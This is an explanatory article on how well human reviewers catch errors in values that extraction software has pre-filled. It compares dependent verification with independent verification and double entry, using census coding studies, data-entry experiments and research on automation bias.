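# Human review of pre-filled extraction results: how often reviewers confirm errors

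## What a reviewer of extracted fields does

Organisations copy values from documents such as supplier invoices, hospital claim forms and employee tax forms into databases. Clerks used to read these values off the page and type them in, but software now does much of the reading. In document extraction, a program reads a document and writes chosen values, such as a total, a date or a name, into named fields. Because programs make mistakes, many organisations have a person confirm or correct the results before they are used. The documents waiting for that person form a review queue, and a field that already holds a value when the person first sees it is a pre-filled field.

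The question of how many wrong values a reviewer catches is older than extraction software. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that the Swedish statistical office had census clerks check each other's work and more or less took this checking for granted until a 1967 study measured it and found that a large share of the errors survived.

### One invoice in the queue

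UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, supplies a ready-made invoice model. It extracts 27 fields for the invoice as a whole, seven for each line item, and the currency. The fields include the vendor's name, purchase order number, due date, net amount, tax, total and IBAN (the number of the bank account to pay).

Suppose a print shop receives an invoice from a paper wholesaler for 1,840.00 euros net plus 368.00 euros of tax, 2,208.00 euros in total. The software fills in nearly every field correctly, but it puts the net amount in the total field.

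To hand the invoice to a person, the automated process creates a task, which UiPath's *About Actions* calls a document validation action, and uploads the document's data to a storage area where the reviewer can work on it. The task's status is Unassigned until somebody takes it on, then Pending, then Completed. When the task is completed, the process downloads the validated data and continues, perhaps to a payment.

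UiPath's *Compact Validation Station* describes the reviewer's screen, which shows the page image on the right and the pre-filled fields on the left. Selecting a field highlights the matching spot on the page. Beside each value is a small image of the place the software took it from, so the reviewer can compare the two. Each value also has two confidence scores, one from the optical character recognition (OCR) engine, which turns the image into text, and one from the extractor, which decides what text belongs in which field. The screen marks scores below 50% in red, 50% to 85% in yellow, 86% to 99% in light green and 100% in green. UiPath advises using the scores for guidance only. A reviewer can also raise a score by validating the value by hand, so a score of 100% may reflect that validation rather than the software's own confidence.

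To confirm a value, the reviewer ticks its box or presses two keys; a third key moves to the next field. Correcting a value takes longer. The reviewer finds the right figure on the page, then either selects it and uses a menu to change the extracted value, or types the new one. The reviewer can also mark a field as missing, or report the whole document as an exception and give a reason.

The crop is of little help on the print shop's invoice. The software read the net amount correctly but took it from the wrong line, so the field and the crop both show 1,840.00. OCR confidence may well be high, since the characters are right. A crop will expose a 3 that the software misread as an 8, but to catch a correct reading of the wrong number, the reviewer has to look at the rest of the page and know what "total" is supposed to mean.

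### Looking at a value and producing it again

Lyberg distinguished two ways of checking coding, the work of turning a written answer such as "brain surgeon" into a category number. In dependent verification, the verifier sees the code that the first clerk assigned and changes it if they judge it wrong. In independent verification, one or more other people code the same answer without seeing the first code, and a rule, such as taking the majority, determines which code is used.

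A reviewer who sees 1,840.00 on the screen and decides whether to accept it is doing dependent verification, with software in place of the first clerk. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) likewise applies a framework that survey researchers had built for dependent verification to people who judge AI suggestions. For independent verification, the print shop would give a second clerk the page and an empty field. She would key 2,208.00, a computer would compare that with the software's 1,840.00, and a third person would resolve the mismatch. The review screen would allow this, because it opens in a fully manual mode when it receives no extraction results, according to UiPath's *Document Understanding user guide*. Both methods have a long history in data entry. Comparing entered values with the source by eye is called visual checking, and keying everything twice so that a computer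 can list the mismatches is called double entry. Experimenters have compared the two directly.

Dependent verification is quick and cheap and disrupts the flow of work very little. But Lyberg wrote that verifiers tend to leave wrong codes unchanged because the existing code influences their judgement. Statistics Sweden often used the rule of thumb that half of the wrong codes would remain uncorrected.

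Having clerks work independently takes more time and money, and it does not protect against a misunderstanding they share. In Lyberg's example from the coding of causes of death, two clerks who had not read the instructions to the end could outvote one who had. If two clerks both believe that "total" excludes tax, they will both enter 1,840.00, and the computer will report no mismatch.

### Counting the errors that remain

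Undercorrection is accepting a wrong value, as when the print shop's reviewer confirms 1,840.00 as the total. Overcorrection is changing or rejecting a right value, as when the software correctly reads a letter O in the invoice number and the reviewer changes it to a zero. Beck and colleagues define the undercorrection rate as the number of wrong values accepted divided by all wrong values, and the overcorrection rate as the number of right values rejected divided by all right values. The catch rate is the share of wrong pre-filled values that the reviewer notices and changes, which equals one minus the undercorrection rate.

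Three quantities then determine how many errors remain. Let *e* be the share of fields that are wrong when they reach the reviewer, *c* the catch rate and *o* the overcorrection rate. Of the wrong fields, a share 1 − *c* stays wrong. Of the right fields, which make up 1 − *e* of the total, the reviewer spoils a share *o*. If every correction is itself right, the residual error rate, the share of fields still wrong after review, is

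*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Suppose 2% of 10,000 fields are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors and introduces none.

| | 200 fields wrong on arrival | 9,800 fields right on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer confirms | 100 (undercorrection) | 9,800 |
| Reviewer changes | 100 (caught) | 0 (overcorrection) |

So 100 errors remain in the 10,000 fields, or 1%. At 27 fields per invoice, 10,000 fields is about 370 invoices, so if each error is on a different invoice, more than a quarter of the invoices still contain a mistake. The formula gives every mistake the same weight, although a wrong bank account sends money to the wrong place and a wrong shipping method may cost nothing.

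Even a low rate of overcorrection can matter, because most fields are right to begin with. Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec*, the share of all fields that are wrong and get corrected, is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*, the share that are right and get spoiled. If 2% of 10,000 fields are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, 100 fields are corrected, but spoiling just over 1% of the 9,800 right fields cancels that gain. This also assumes that every correction is right, and Lyberg noted that a verifier may replace one wrong code with another. If that happens in a tenth of the 100 corrections, 110 errors remain instead of 100, before counting any spoiled fields.

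Lyberg used the same arithmetic, without the overcorrection term, to argue about which clerks should code and which should check. Suppose one group miscodes 20% of items and another 10%, and checking catches half the errors whoever does it. If the weager group codes and the stronger group checks, the usual arrangement, 10% of codes remain wrong. If the groups swap jobs, 5% do. For extraction, the same reasoning favours better software over better reviewers, because halving *e* halves the remaining errors, provided the catch rate stays the same.

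### Removing errors and recording an approval

If the catch rate is zero and the reviewer changes nothing, the residual error rate is *e*, the same as before the review, but the organisation now has a record that a person approved the document.

UiPath's screen makes such an outcome easy to reach. Reviewers don't have to tick the box for every field. After they press the save button, they can press another marked "Continue & save", which confirms every field still unticked. This sensibly spares a reviewer who has read the whole invoice carefully from ticking 27 boxes. But a reviewer who has read none of it can press the same button, and the wholesaler's invoice goes through with 1,840.00 as its total. Once the task is complete, the validation cannot be reverted.

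The usual management figures don't show which of these happened. The dashboards described in UiPath's *Action Center user guide* show the number of tasks in each state, the average time to complete one, and how individual users handle theirs, but not the catch rate. To calculate that, someone has to know which values were wrong before review, for instance by having a sample keyed again, or by planting wrong values (seeded errors) and seeing how many the reviewers find. The edit rate, the share of fields that reviewers change, is easier to log, but a low one can mean either accurate software or an inattentive reviewer.

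An approval may be useful even when it catches no errors, for example by showing who authorised a payment. Lyberg also defended checking that removed few errors, arguing that the mere existence of quality control has a "salutary psychological effect" on everyone involved in the coding. That defence is much weaker when software does the first pass, because clerks may take more care if they know a colleague will look at their work, but the prospect of review doesn't affect an extraction model's output.

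### Why a reviewer might let a wrong value stand

Researchers who study how people work with machines have two overlapping terms for this failure. One is automation bias, which means following an automated suggestion instead of examining the evidence oneself. Mosier and colleagues describe it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring). They separate errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not detect it. Accepting 1,840.00 as the total is an error of commission. An error of omission would occur if the software missed a discount on the invoice and left that field empty, and the reviewer checked the filled fields without looking for a discount.

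Automation complacency is checking an automated system less closely because it is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency towards it, finds broad agreement among researchers on a slightly wider definition: a person monitors an automated system less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. For example, a reviewer at the print shop might stop looking at the page image because the software read the wholesaler's last 200 invoices correctly. The next invoice lists two bank accounts with a note that the old one is about to close, and the software picks the old one.

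Automation bias and complacency differ partly in what triggers them. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* attributes automation bias to the mere presence of an automated system, possibly because accepting its output is the easiest thing to do. On that account, a reviewer could show it on the first invoice, while complacency of the kind just described develops only after a run of correctly pre-filled ones. But *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias in doctors as accepting the system's guidance and no longer searching for confirming evidence. A manager watching a review queue could not tell that from complacency, and either one lowers the catch rate.

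One claim about review queues that grows out of this work is that people confirm errors they would not have made when keying from the page. In the print shop example, this means the reviewer would have typed 2,208.00 if given the invoice and an empty field. A low catch rate alone does not establish the claim, because some fields are wrong due to a smudged page or an odd layout, and a person keying them might have got them wrong too. To test it, researchers would give the same documents to a second group with empty fields and compare the two groups on the fields that the software got wrong. Even if the claim holds, keying is not necessarily the better method overall, because people who type 10,000 values also make mistakes in the 9,800 that the software had right. If they got 1% of all the fields wrong, they would leave 100 errors, as many as the reviewer left in the worked case.

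The other claim is that people check less well as the software gets better. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists a generally reliable system among the conditions in which people are least likely to catch its errors, along with doing several tasks at once and nearing the end of a shift. Suppose reviewers catch half the errors, and better software cuts the share of wrong fields from 2% to 1.5%, so that 10,000 fields contain 150 errors instead of 200. If the catch rate then falls below a third, more errors remain after review than before the improvement. If the software instead cuts the share to 1%, review cannot leave more errors than before, but a reviewer who caught nothing would cancel the gain. A drop in the catch rate could also have another cause. Better software may remove the garbled and obvious mistakes and leave the plausible ones, such as a net amount in the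 field for the total, which are harder to spot even with the same attention. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to keep the errors the same and vary only how often they occur.

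## Checking a value by eye compared with keying it again

Keying the wholesaler's invoice again would probably have exposed the wrong total, but it takes longer than ticking a box. Researchers who copy data from paper forms face the same trade-off, and some have compared the two methods by having one group check entered values by eye while another keys them again. Keying again, known as double entry, was more accurate each time. The experiments agree less on how much more accurate it was, and on whether checking by eye is much better than not checking.

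Double entry goes back at least to the 1940s, when data reached computers on punched cards or tape. A verification machine compared two sets of cards and detected any differences. Many websites still ask people to type a new password or an email address twice to catch errors in the same way. This fails if the person copies and pastes the address from one box to the other, because the website then compares the entry with itself.

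### How many errors each method leaves

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking or single entry (keying the data once with no check). After training, each student entered 30 data sheets containing six types of data. The visual checkers ended up with roughly 30 times as many errors as the double-entry group (2,958% more).

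The visual checkers also did not do significantly better than the students who never checked. This is the most direct test of whether looking over one's entries helps, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. With about 65 students per method, differences between careful and careless typists could easily hide one.

The errors that remained after checking led 66% of the visual checkers to a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which indicates how consistently a questionnaire's questions measure the same thing. Alpha usually lies between 0 and 1, and some of the students' values were off by more than .40.

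These students were looking back over numbers they had just typed, whereas a reviewer of extracted fields looks at values that somebody or something else entered. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) came closer to that situation in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*. They made deliberate errors while entering 20 data sheets, then randomly assigned 412 undergraduates to find and correct the errors by double entry, visual checking, reading aloud with a partner, or reading aloud alone. Double entry was again substantially more accurate than the other methods.

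The student poster *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015) compares the same four methods. By its rough figures, visual checking and reading aloud without a partner each left at least twice as many errors as double entry, and reading aloud with a partner left about five times as many.

The gap between twice as many errors and 30 times as many may exist partly because a ratio becomes very large when the better method leaves almost no errors. If double entry leaves one error and visual checking leaves 30, the ratio is 30 even if both groups keyed thousands of values. The instructions may matter too. Students asked to find errors know that there are some, but nobody tells the print shop's reviewer that an invoice is wrong.

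The most informative figures come from working operators at the Japanese Registry of Renal Transplantation. In *A comparison of error detection rates*, Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003) randomly allocated 560 case report forms (the paper forms on which clinical studies record each patient's data) to two operators, who keyed them once. They found errors in 358 of the 104,720 fields, or 0.34%. They then tried to catch those errors by double entry and by a Japanese practice in which one operator reads the keyed data aloud while a colleague follows along on the original form. They class reading aloud as a kind of visual comparison, and like visual checking it relies on a person to notice the mismatch.

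The researchers ran each method in two versions, one with the operator who had keyed the form and one with a different operator. The counts below are calculated from the detection rates they report.

| Method | Errors caught, of 358 | Errors left | Errors left per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry, different operator | 316 (88.3%) | 42 | 4 |
| Double entry, same operator | 247 (69.0%) | 111 | 11 |
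| Reading aloud, different operator | 213 (59.5%) | 145 | 14 |
| Reading aloud, same operator | 143 (39.9%) | 215 | 21 |

Human comparison caught two errors in five in its weakest version and three in five with a different operator, slightly more than the half that Statistics Sweden assumed for its census coders. Together with the student results, this suggests that checking by eye usually beats not checking, but that people may gain very little from looking over their own work. All four rates may be somewhat too high, because the 358 errors include only those that someone found.

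### Why keying again finds more

To catch the wrong total by eye, the print shop's reviewer has to look away from the 1,840.00 on the screen, find the total on the page, read it, remember it while looking back, and notice that the two numbers differ. She can still tick the box if she skips any of these steps.

A clerk who keys the invoice again starts with an empty field, so unless she can see the software's value, she has to get the number from the page. The computer then compares the two entries character by character, as reliably on the four-hundredth invoice as on the first. The clerk doesn't have to spot differences, and people only have to judge the fields where the entries disagree.

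The clerk will make mistakes of her own, but most of them also show up as mismatches. A wrong value gets through only if both entries contain it, which should be very rare if mistakes fall at random. At the transplant registry, operators got 0.34% of fields wrong, so a different operator should have had about a 0.34% chance of also getting a particular field wrong. At that rate, about one of the 358 errors should have survived double entry, but 42 did.

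One likely reason is that some fields are hard to read or easy to misunderstand, so two people can make the same mistake on them. Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (2008), in *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, used double entry on several databases at one medical centre and found error rates from 2.3% to 26.9%. Some errors were typing mistakes, and others came from misinterpreting the original document. Misinterpretation would also help explain why the registry's operators caught fewer errors when they keyed their own forms again, since someone who has misread a doctor's 7 as a 1 may well do so again.

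Errors can remain even after the computer flags a mismatch. Barchard and colleagues examined the mistakes their double-entry students made and found that the students had always made the two entries match without getting the value right, sometimes by introducing a new error. At the print shop, this would happen if the clerk saw 1,840.00 and 2,208.00 side by side, wrongly assumed that she had mistyped, and changed her own figure to match.

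Barchard and colleagues suggest directing people's attention to the original sheet when they resolve a mismatch, and perhaps having someone new resolve it. Clinical research already has a version of this. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a review that pools published error rates, defines double data entry as two people entering the data independently and a third, independent person resolving the discrepancies. This is a stronger check than having a student key against an existing entry and then resolve her own mismatches.

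### Whether the extra time explains the advantage

Double entry usually takes longer. The registry spent 74.8 hours on it, 29% more than the 57.9 hours it spent on reading aloud. If those totals cover both versions of each method, the extra 16.9 hours caught 207 more errors, about one every five minutes. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* also found double entry slowest and lists three earlier studies with the same result, including a 2013 comparison by Barchard and Verenikina. It notes one exception, a 2014 study by Kawamoto and colleagues in which double entry was the fastest. An experienced typist may need less time to key a number than to look back and forth between two copies of it.

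In *Visual Checking*, Erosa, Anderson and colleagues (2012) set out to test whether people who spend longer with the data find more errors, whatever method they use. Students practised on five data sheets, then checked 20 more by visual checking, double entry or reading aloud with a partner. These are the averages from their conference handout.

| Method | Minutes taken | Correct entries | Correct entries "controlling for time" |
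|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 39.49 | 679.71 | 678.02 |
| Reading aloud | 34.78 | 677.69 | 677.71 |
| Visual checking | 28.00 | 675.11 | 677.28 |

Double entry took 41% longer than visual checking and produced 4.6 more correct entries, or about two and a half minutes of extra work per additional correct value. The differences in time were statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not. If the methods were equally accurate, gaps this large would still appear by chance about 9% of the time. Reading aloud occupies two people, so its 35 minutes may represent 70 minutes of labour, which would make it less of a compromise between the other two methods than it looks.

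Erosa and colleagues conclude that double entry remains more accurate after allowing for time, and report the difference as highly significant, but there is good reason to doubt their test. The usual procedure is to predict each person's accuracy from the time they took, subtract the prediction from their actual score, and compare the remainders between methods. These remainders average zero, but the figures in the last column are all around 678. They also rise in a straight line with the minutes taken, by about 0.064 correct entries per minute whichever two methods one compares, as the predictions would. The last column therefore seems to contain the predicted scores, which differ between methods only because the times differ.

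If this reading is right, the missing step can be done by hand. Subtracting the last column from the actual scores shows that double entry did 1.7 entries better than its time predicts, reading aloud did almost exactly as predicted, and visual checking did 2.2 entries worse. Time would then explain about 0.7 of the 4.6 entries that separate double entry from visual checking. This supports Erosa and colleagues' conclusion, but only weakly without a valid significance test. The number of participants is also unclear, since the handout gives 117 in one place and 188 in another. Its statistics for raw accuracy fit the smaller number, while those for adjusted accuracy fit the larger.

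The transplant registry data are better evidence that time is not the main cause. When forms were keyed again, a different operator caught 88.3% of the errors and the same operator caught 69.0%, although the task should take about as long for either.

### What carries over to extracted fields

Most of the people in these experiments were undergraduates, some of them earning course credit after a short training video. Someone who processes invoices every day knows what a bank account number should look like, and practice may well improve checking more than keying. But the registry's operators worked on real forms and made few mistakes, and double entry still caught about 29 percentage points more errors than reading aloud, whether the same operator or a different one did the second pass. The ranking of the methods probably holds outside the classroom, though the exact figures may not. Barchard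 also worked on most of the student experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

A bigger difference is that people made the errors in these experiments. If a typist enters 2,208 as 2,280, a reviewer who looks for 2,280 on the page won't find it. But when extraction software puts the net amount in the total field, a reviewer may find that number on the page and stop looking. Double entry should do comparatively well on errors like this, since a clerk with an empty field has to work out which figure is the total. The software also counts as a different operator, which should help because it is unlikely to misread handwriting in quite the way a clerk does, though both can go wrong on a smudged page.

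Software also tends to repeat its errors. If it misreads one supplier's layout, it will probably do so on every invoice from that supplier. A reviewer who notices the problem once can look for it from then on, which isn't possible when human slips are scattered. The data-entry experiments didn't measure how much this would help visual checking.

The experiments don't show whether one person who keys a value once is more accurate than one person who checks a value that is already there. Double entry is more accurate because a computer compares two entries, and keying a value once doesn't allow that comparison. The single-entry group in Barchard and Pace doesn't settle the question either. The visual checkers in that study also keyed the data themselves, so the study compared keying with keying plus checking, and neither group started from values that a machine had filled in.

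We can at least use the registry's figures to see what the answer depends on. Suppose a reviewer catches 59.5% of the software's errors, a clerk keying from scratch gets 0.34% of fields wrong, and keying again and comparing the result with the software's values catches 88.3% of the software's errors. Suppose also that nobody changes a correct value to a wrong one. Here is how many errors would remain in 10,000 fields.

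| Method | Software gets 2% wrong | Software gets 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every value | 200 | 50 |
| Reviewer checks every value | 81 | 20 |
| Clerk keys once, without the software | 34 | 34 |
| Clerk keys, computer compares with the software | 23 | 6 |

When the software gets 2% of fields wrong, the print shop would do better to ignore it and have a clerk key everything once. At 0.5%, the reviewer leaves fewer errors than the clerk. They leave the same number when the software gets about 0.84% wrong. Keying and comparing leaves the fewest errors in both columns, but it loses most of the labour savings expected from the software.

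The table applies catch rates from transplant forms to a machine's mistakes, so the break-even point is only an illustration. It also makes the generous assumption that the reviewer's catch rate stays the same as the software improves. To use real numbers, an organisation needs the software's error rate and its own staff's error rate on the same documents. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms Processing* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) makes this kind of comparison, using questionnaires from 200 randomly selected patients to measure the share of numbers that automated scanning, single entry and double entry each got right. The study measured each process from start to finish, so it does not show how many of the software's errors a person would catch if shown the results.

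The experiments also give only limited evidence of why visual checkers miss errors, because double entry changes two conditions at once. A visual checker sees the value before reading the page, and she has to do the comparing herself. She may miss some errors through simple lapses in comparing two numbers, and others because the value on the screen makes her expect to find it on the page.

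## How a value already filled in sways the person who judges it

Census coding shows the influence of an existing value more clearly than data entry does, because the verifier has to judge which code fits an answer rather than compare two numbers. If she sees the code 411 beside the answer "brain surgeon", that code may affect her judgment.

### How many errors survived in the 1965 census

By 1967, Statistics Sweden had seen evaluation results from the US Bureau of the Census that raised doubts about dependent verification. According to Lyberg, the office responded by sampling verified census forms from areas covering about 70% of the population and having three especially skilled coders code them again without seeing each other's work. The standard was the code that at least two of them agreed on, or an expert's decision if all three differed. The office then compared this standard with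 the first clerk's code and with the code after verification.

Lyberg gives detailed counts for an easy variable and a hard one in one of the subsamples.

| | Relationship to head of household (one digit) | Industry (three digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,152 | 553 |
| All three skilled coders agreed | 1,147 | 475 |
| Wrong codes before verification | 19 | 80 |
| Wrong codes after verification | 9 | 53 |
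| Reduction | 53% | 34% |

The verifiers left about half of the errors uncorrected on the easy variable, in line with the office's rule of thumb. They did worse on industry, where about 15% of the codes were wrong before verification and nearly 10% were still wrong afterwards.

These reductions are net figures. The error count stayed the same when a verifier replaced a wrong code with another wrong code, and it rose when she changed a correct code to a wrong one. The verifiers may therefore have noticed more than 34% of the wrong industry codes.

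Lyberg also doubts that the standard was fair to dependent verification. For example, two skilled coders might class a man who sells timber for a sawmill under sawmills, and the third might class him under wholesale trade. If the first clerk chose wholesale trade and the verifier left it, the study counts a surviving error, even though one of the best coders in the office chose the same code. Lyberg calls such disagreements "less serious" and concludes that counting them as errors probably makes dependent verification look less effective than it was. The skilled coders also changed some of their own codes when they coded the same material again three weeks later.

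This objection is strongest for industry, where the three disagreed on 78 cases. For relationship to the head of household, they disagreed on five cases, so at most five of the nine surviving errors could be disputed.

### The same experts with and without the earlier codes

The Swedish study doesn't separate the influence of the existing code from the ability of the verifiers, who may have been no better at assigning industry codes than the clerks they checked. An American study comes closer to separating the two because the same people worked with and without an existing code.

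The US National Center for Health Statistics assigns numerical codes to the medical conditions that doctors list on death certificates, and it was processing almost two million certificates a year when this study was done. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, had six of the centre's best coders recode about 9,000 certificates that its clerks had already coded. Two of the six coded each certificate, one with the codes of two earlier clerks in view and the other without any earlier codes. Each expert coded five batches in each role, with roles assigned at random.

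After Harris and French excluded cases where the experts were wrong, experts who had not seen the earlier codes found the original clerk wrong in 4.27% of codes, and those who had seen them found her wrong in 3.60%. Seeing the earlier codes therefore led the best coders available to miss about one in six real errors. The gap may be larger, because when the two experts disagreed, Harris and French checked whether at least three of the other four coders agreed with one of them, and the expert who saw the earlier codes had already seen two of those four answers.

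Seeing the earlier work also helped the experts. By the same slightly biased rule, they got 0.56% of codes wrong when they could see it and 1.26% when they could not, and all six did better with it. A correct code already on the sheet keeps a coder from making her own mistakes. An existing value sways the checker towards it whether it is right or wrong, which helps on the 96% of codes that are right and does harm on the rest.

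Harris and French also had ten other strong coders do ordinary dependent verification, with the original clerk's codes in view. They caught 811 of the 1,180 errors (69%) and missed 31%. That is at the good end of the range from earlier studies, in which dependent verifiers missed between 30% and 70% of errors, depending on how hard the coding was. But the ten coders also marked 357 correct codes as wrong, which earlier verifiers had hardly ever done.

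Unusual conditions probably explain both figures. These verifiers knew that researchers would analyse their work, whereas nobody reviewed a dependent verifier's work in normal production. In 1973, when the centre used this method routinely, it also paid cash awards to coders who processed more than the average volume. A verifier had to retype only the records she changed, so agreeing with the first clerk was the quickest way to earn an award. The study's rules may also have inflated the 357, because they counted any difference as an error. In normal production, a verifier could substitute the code she preferred in an ambiguous case without charging the clerk with an error.

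The verifiers' misses and false alarms almost cancelled out in their estimate of the clerks' error rate. They attributed 1,168 errors (811 + 357) to the clerks, a rate of 4.24%, which is close to the true rate. A manager who compared only those two rates would conclude that the checking was nearly perfect. If all 357 changes had replaced a right code with a wrong one, verification would have removed a net 454 errors, or 38%, not far from the Swedish result for industry.

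A verifier who misses errors also makes bad batches look acceptable. The centre inspected a sample from each batch of certificates and had the whole batch recoded if the verifier found too many errors in the sample. Harris calculates in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* that, under one such sampling plan, a batch with 14% of its codes wrong would pass about 5% of the time if the verifier caught every error in the sample, and 71% of the time if she missed half.

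### Letting a majority decide

In the full version of independent verification, three people code the same answer separately, a computer or a clerk compares the results, and the code that at least two coders chose becomes the final code. The 1960 US census used this system.

Once the first two coders agree, the third can't change the outcome. In the sequential version, the office therefore calls on a third coder only when the first two differ, which gives the same result at a much lower cost. The US and Swedish censuses of 1970 both used this version, although the expense kept Statistics Sweden from applying it throughout. By 1986, Statistics Sweden had more or less replaced dependent verification with independent verification.

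Harris reports that the US health statistics centre switched its medical coding to two coders and an adjudicator in 1982. Under the old system, all three coders had agreed on 90.3% of codes, and the centre calculated that it would need an adjudicator for only 6.7%. The change, together with smaller samples, cut staff time spent measuring coding quality by 75%.

A majority of independent coders is unlikely to agree on a wrong code. If three coders each get 10% of answers wrong, independently of one another, at least two of them will be wrong about the same answer 2.8% of the time, and they must also pick the same wrong code to form a majority. Starting from the same 10% error rate, dependent verification that catches half of the errors would leave 5% of answers wrong. Lyberg cites tests in which an expert judged the agreed code to be wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, though he adds that even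 experts make mistakes in complex coding.

Independent coders sometimes make the same mistake, however. In Harris and French's data, an adjudicator who reviewed only the codes on which two independent coders differed would have attributed 852 errors to the original clerks, which is 72% of the 1,180 and hardly more than the 811 that the dependent verifiers caught. Many of the rest must have been errors that both coders made. Harris and French still preferred independent verification, because they doubted that dependent verifiers in daily production would be as careful as those in the study while keeping the low cost that makes dependent checking attractive.

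Some shared errors come from the instructions. In a study of industry codes in the Swedish Labour Force Survey, only about 24% of the errors were entirely the coder's fault. Most of the others came from the classification itself or the aids coders used to apply it.

When verification is dependent, Lyberg proposes putting the better coders on the first pass and the weaker ones on checking, the reverse of the usual arrangement. He calculates that this would leave 5% of codes wrong instead of 10%, assuming both groups catch half of the errors they check. Even if the weaker group caught nothing, the better coders' 10% of errors would remain, which is no worse than the usual arrangement. The swap could do worse only if the stronger group caught more than half of the errors. If they caught 70%, the usual arrangement would leave 6% wrong, and the weaker group would have to catch more than 40% for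 the swap to beat it.

Lyberg writes that planners suggested the swap for both the 1965 and the 1970 census and met "psychological resistance among management", presumably because managers see checking as senior work. With extraction software, nobody chooses the order, because the software always goes first, whether or not it is the stronger coder.

### Fields that need judgement and fields that don't

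Harris reports that dependent verification works better for what he calls non-judgemental coding, such as a person's sex, age or place of birth, than for medical conditions, which take extensive training to code. He gives no catch rates for the simple items, but the Swedish rates of 53% for a one-digit code and 34% for industry differ in the same direction.

The likely reason is that the verifier of a simple item forms her own answer at a glance. If she reads "female" on the certificate, she would notice a code for male. For a medical condition or an industry, she would have to consult a manual to reach her own answer, and until she does, the code on the sheet is the only answer she has.

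An invoice contains both kinds of field. To check the invoice number, the reviewer only needs to compare it with the number on the page. To check the due date, she may have to work out "30 days from delivery", and to check the total, she has to know what the shop counts as a total. If these fields behave like the census variables, reviewers will catch fewer errors in the due date and the total, and an average catch rate for the whole queue won't show the difference. Reviewers can also miss many errors in simple fields, since nearly half of those in the easy Swedish variable went uncorrected.

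### Four explanations

*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which coders who checked other people's codes missed at least half of the errors. In another task, fieldworkers who updated a list of the homes in an area added only 81% of the missing homes. The researchers wanted to understand how verifiers think and to design better dependent checks. They drew four principles from social psychology, which Beck and colleagues summarise.

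First, people try to save mental effort. To judge an industry code properly, a verifier has to recode it, and she usually arrives at the code already there. The death-certificate verifiers of 1973 had another reason to skip this work, since every change meant more typing.

People also decide by rules of thumb instead of weighing each case. The print shop's reviewer may accept 1,840.00 because it looks like an invoice total, appears on the page and is about what the shop usually pays this wholesaler. These are sensible signs that a value is right, but they are also true of the net amount.

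Trust in the source can also override reasoning. A verifier may go easy on a colleague she likes or a clerk known for accuracy, and a reviewer may do the same for software she considers competent. This can be rational. If the software is right 98% of the time, its answer is good evidence, and a reviewer who is unsure should give it some weight. But her approval then adds less than it appears to, because part of her confidence came from the software.

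The fourth principle is that people expect a system to be logical, so they look for the reason behind a suggestion and may supply one themselves. A reviewer who notices that the total leaves out the tax might suppose that the software has recognised the wholesaler as exempt. The reviewer would have no such explanation for a typing slip such as 2,280 for 2,208.

These explanations are difficult to distinguish using results alone, because an accepted error looks the same whether the reviewer was lazy, trusted the value or assumed a pattern. Beck and colleagues tested the first three with AI output but left out the fourth, because an accepted error would not show that the reviewer had assumed a pattern.

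### Wrong addresses and wrong answers

People also seem to leave wrong information alone in several settings outside coding offices. The dissertation *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and their Effects on Survey Estimates* examines fieldworkers who start from an existing address list. They tended to leave out homes that the list omitted and to keep entries that didn't belong on it. Keeping wrong entries is more surprising, because a fieldworker can see them on the list, while nothing there prompts her to think of a missing home. The dissertation found little evidence that the omissions would change survey estimates much.

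Survey organisations also pre-fill questionnaires. When they return to the same people or businesses, they often print the previous answer on the new form and ask the respondent to confirm or change it. According to Holmberg's *Pre-printing Effects in Official Statistics*, they do this to make data collection more efficient, let respondents correct old mistakes and save them work. Some also believe pre-printing reduces measurement error and false variation between surveys.

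In an early study of the Swedish Labour Force Survey, which Lyberg describes, only 40% of the apparent moves between major occupation groups were real, and coding errors produced the rest. Showing the previous answer should remove much of this false variation. But it could also remove real moves, if people who have changed jobs confirm the old entry, and the resulting figures would look just as stable.

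In *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, Eggs and Jäckle (2015) studied a survey that reminded respondents of their earlier answers about welfare benefits before asking about their current ones. Some of the reminders were false, and official records showed which benefits respondents had received. A large proportion of those given a false reminder accepted it.

The pattern of acceptance doesn't fit the effort principle very well. Survey researchers call it satisficing when a respondent gives an answer that is just good enough to get through the interview. Eggs and Jäckle found that neither the usual predictors of satisficing nor signs of it elsewhere in the interview predicted who would accept a false reminder. People with a more complicated history of benefits were more likely to accept one, and personality seemed to play a part. Respondents apparently accepted false reminders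 because they couldn't easily reconstruct the truth, even if they were trying. That agrees with the results for industry codes and medical conditions, and it suggests that telling reviewers to pay more attention may do little for the hardest fields. Unlike the print shop's reviewer, though, who has the invoice on her screen, a survey respondent has only her memory.

### Wrong figures in tax returns

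Tax authorities in several countries fill in parts of people's returns with information from employers and banks. Finland introduced this for some taxpayers between 1995 and 2004. Kotakorpi and Laamanen analysed the Finnish returns and found that people with pre-filled forms were more likely to report the items that were filled in and less likely to claim deductions that were not filled in. Many accepted the pre-filled return unchanged. The researchers didn't have the taxpayers' true incomes, so they couldn't tell how many of these returns were wrong.

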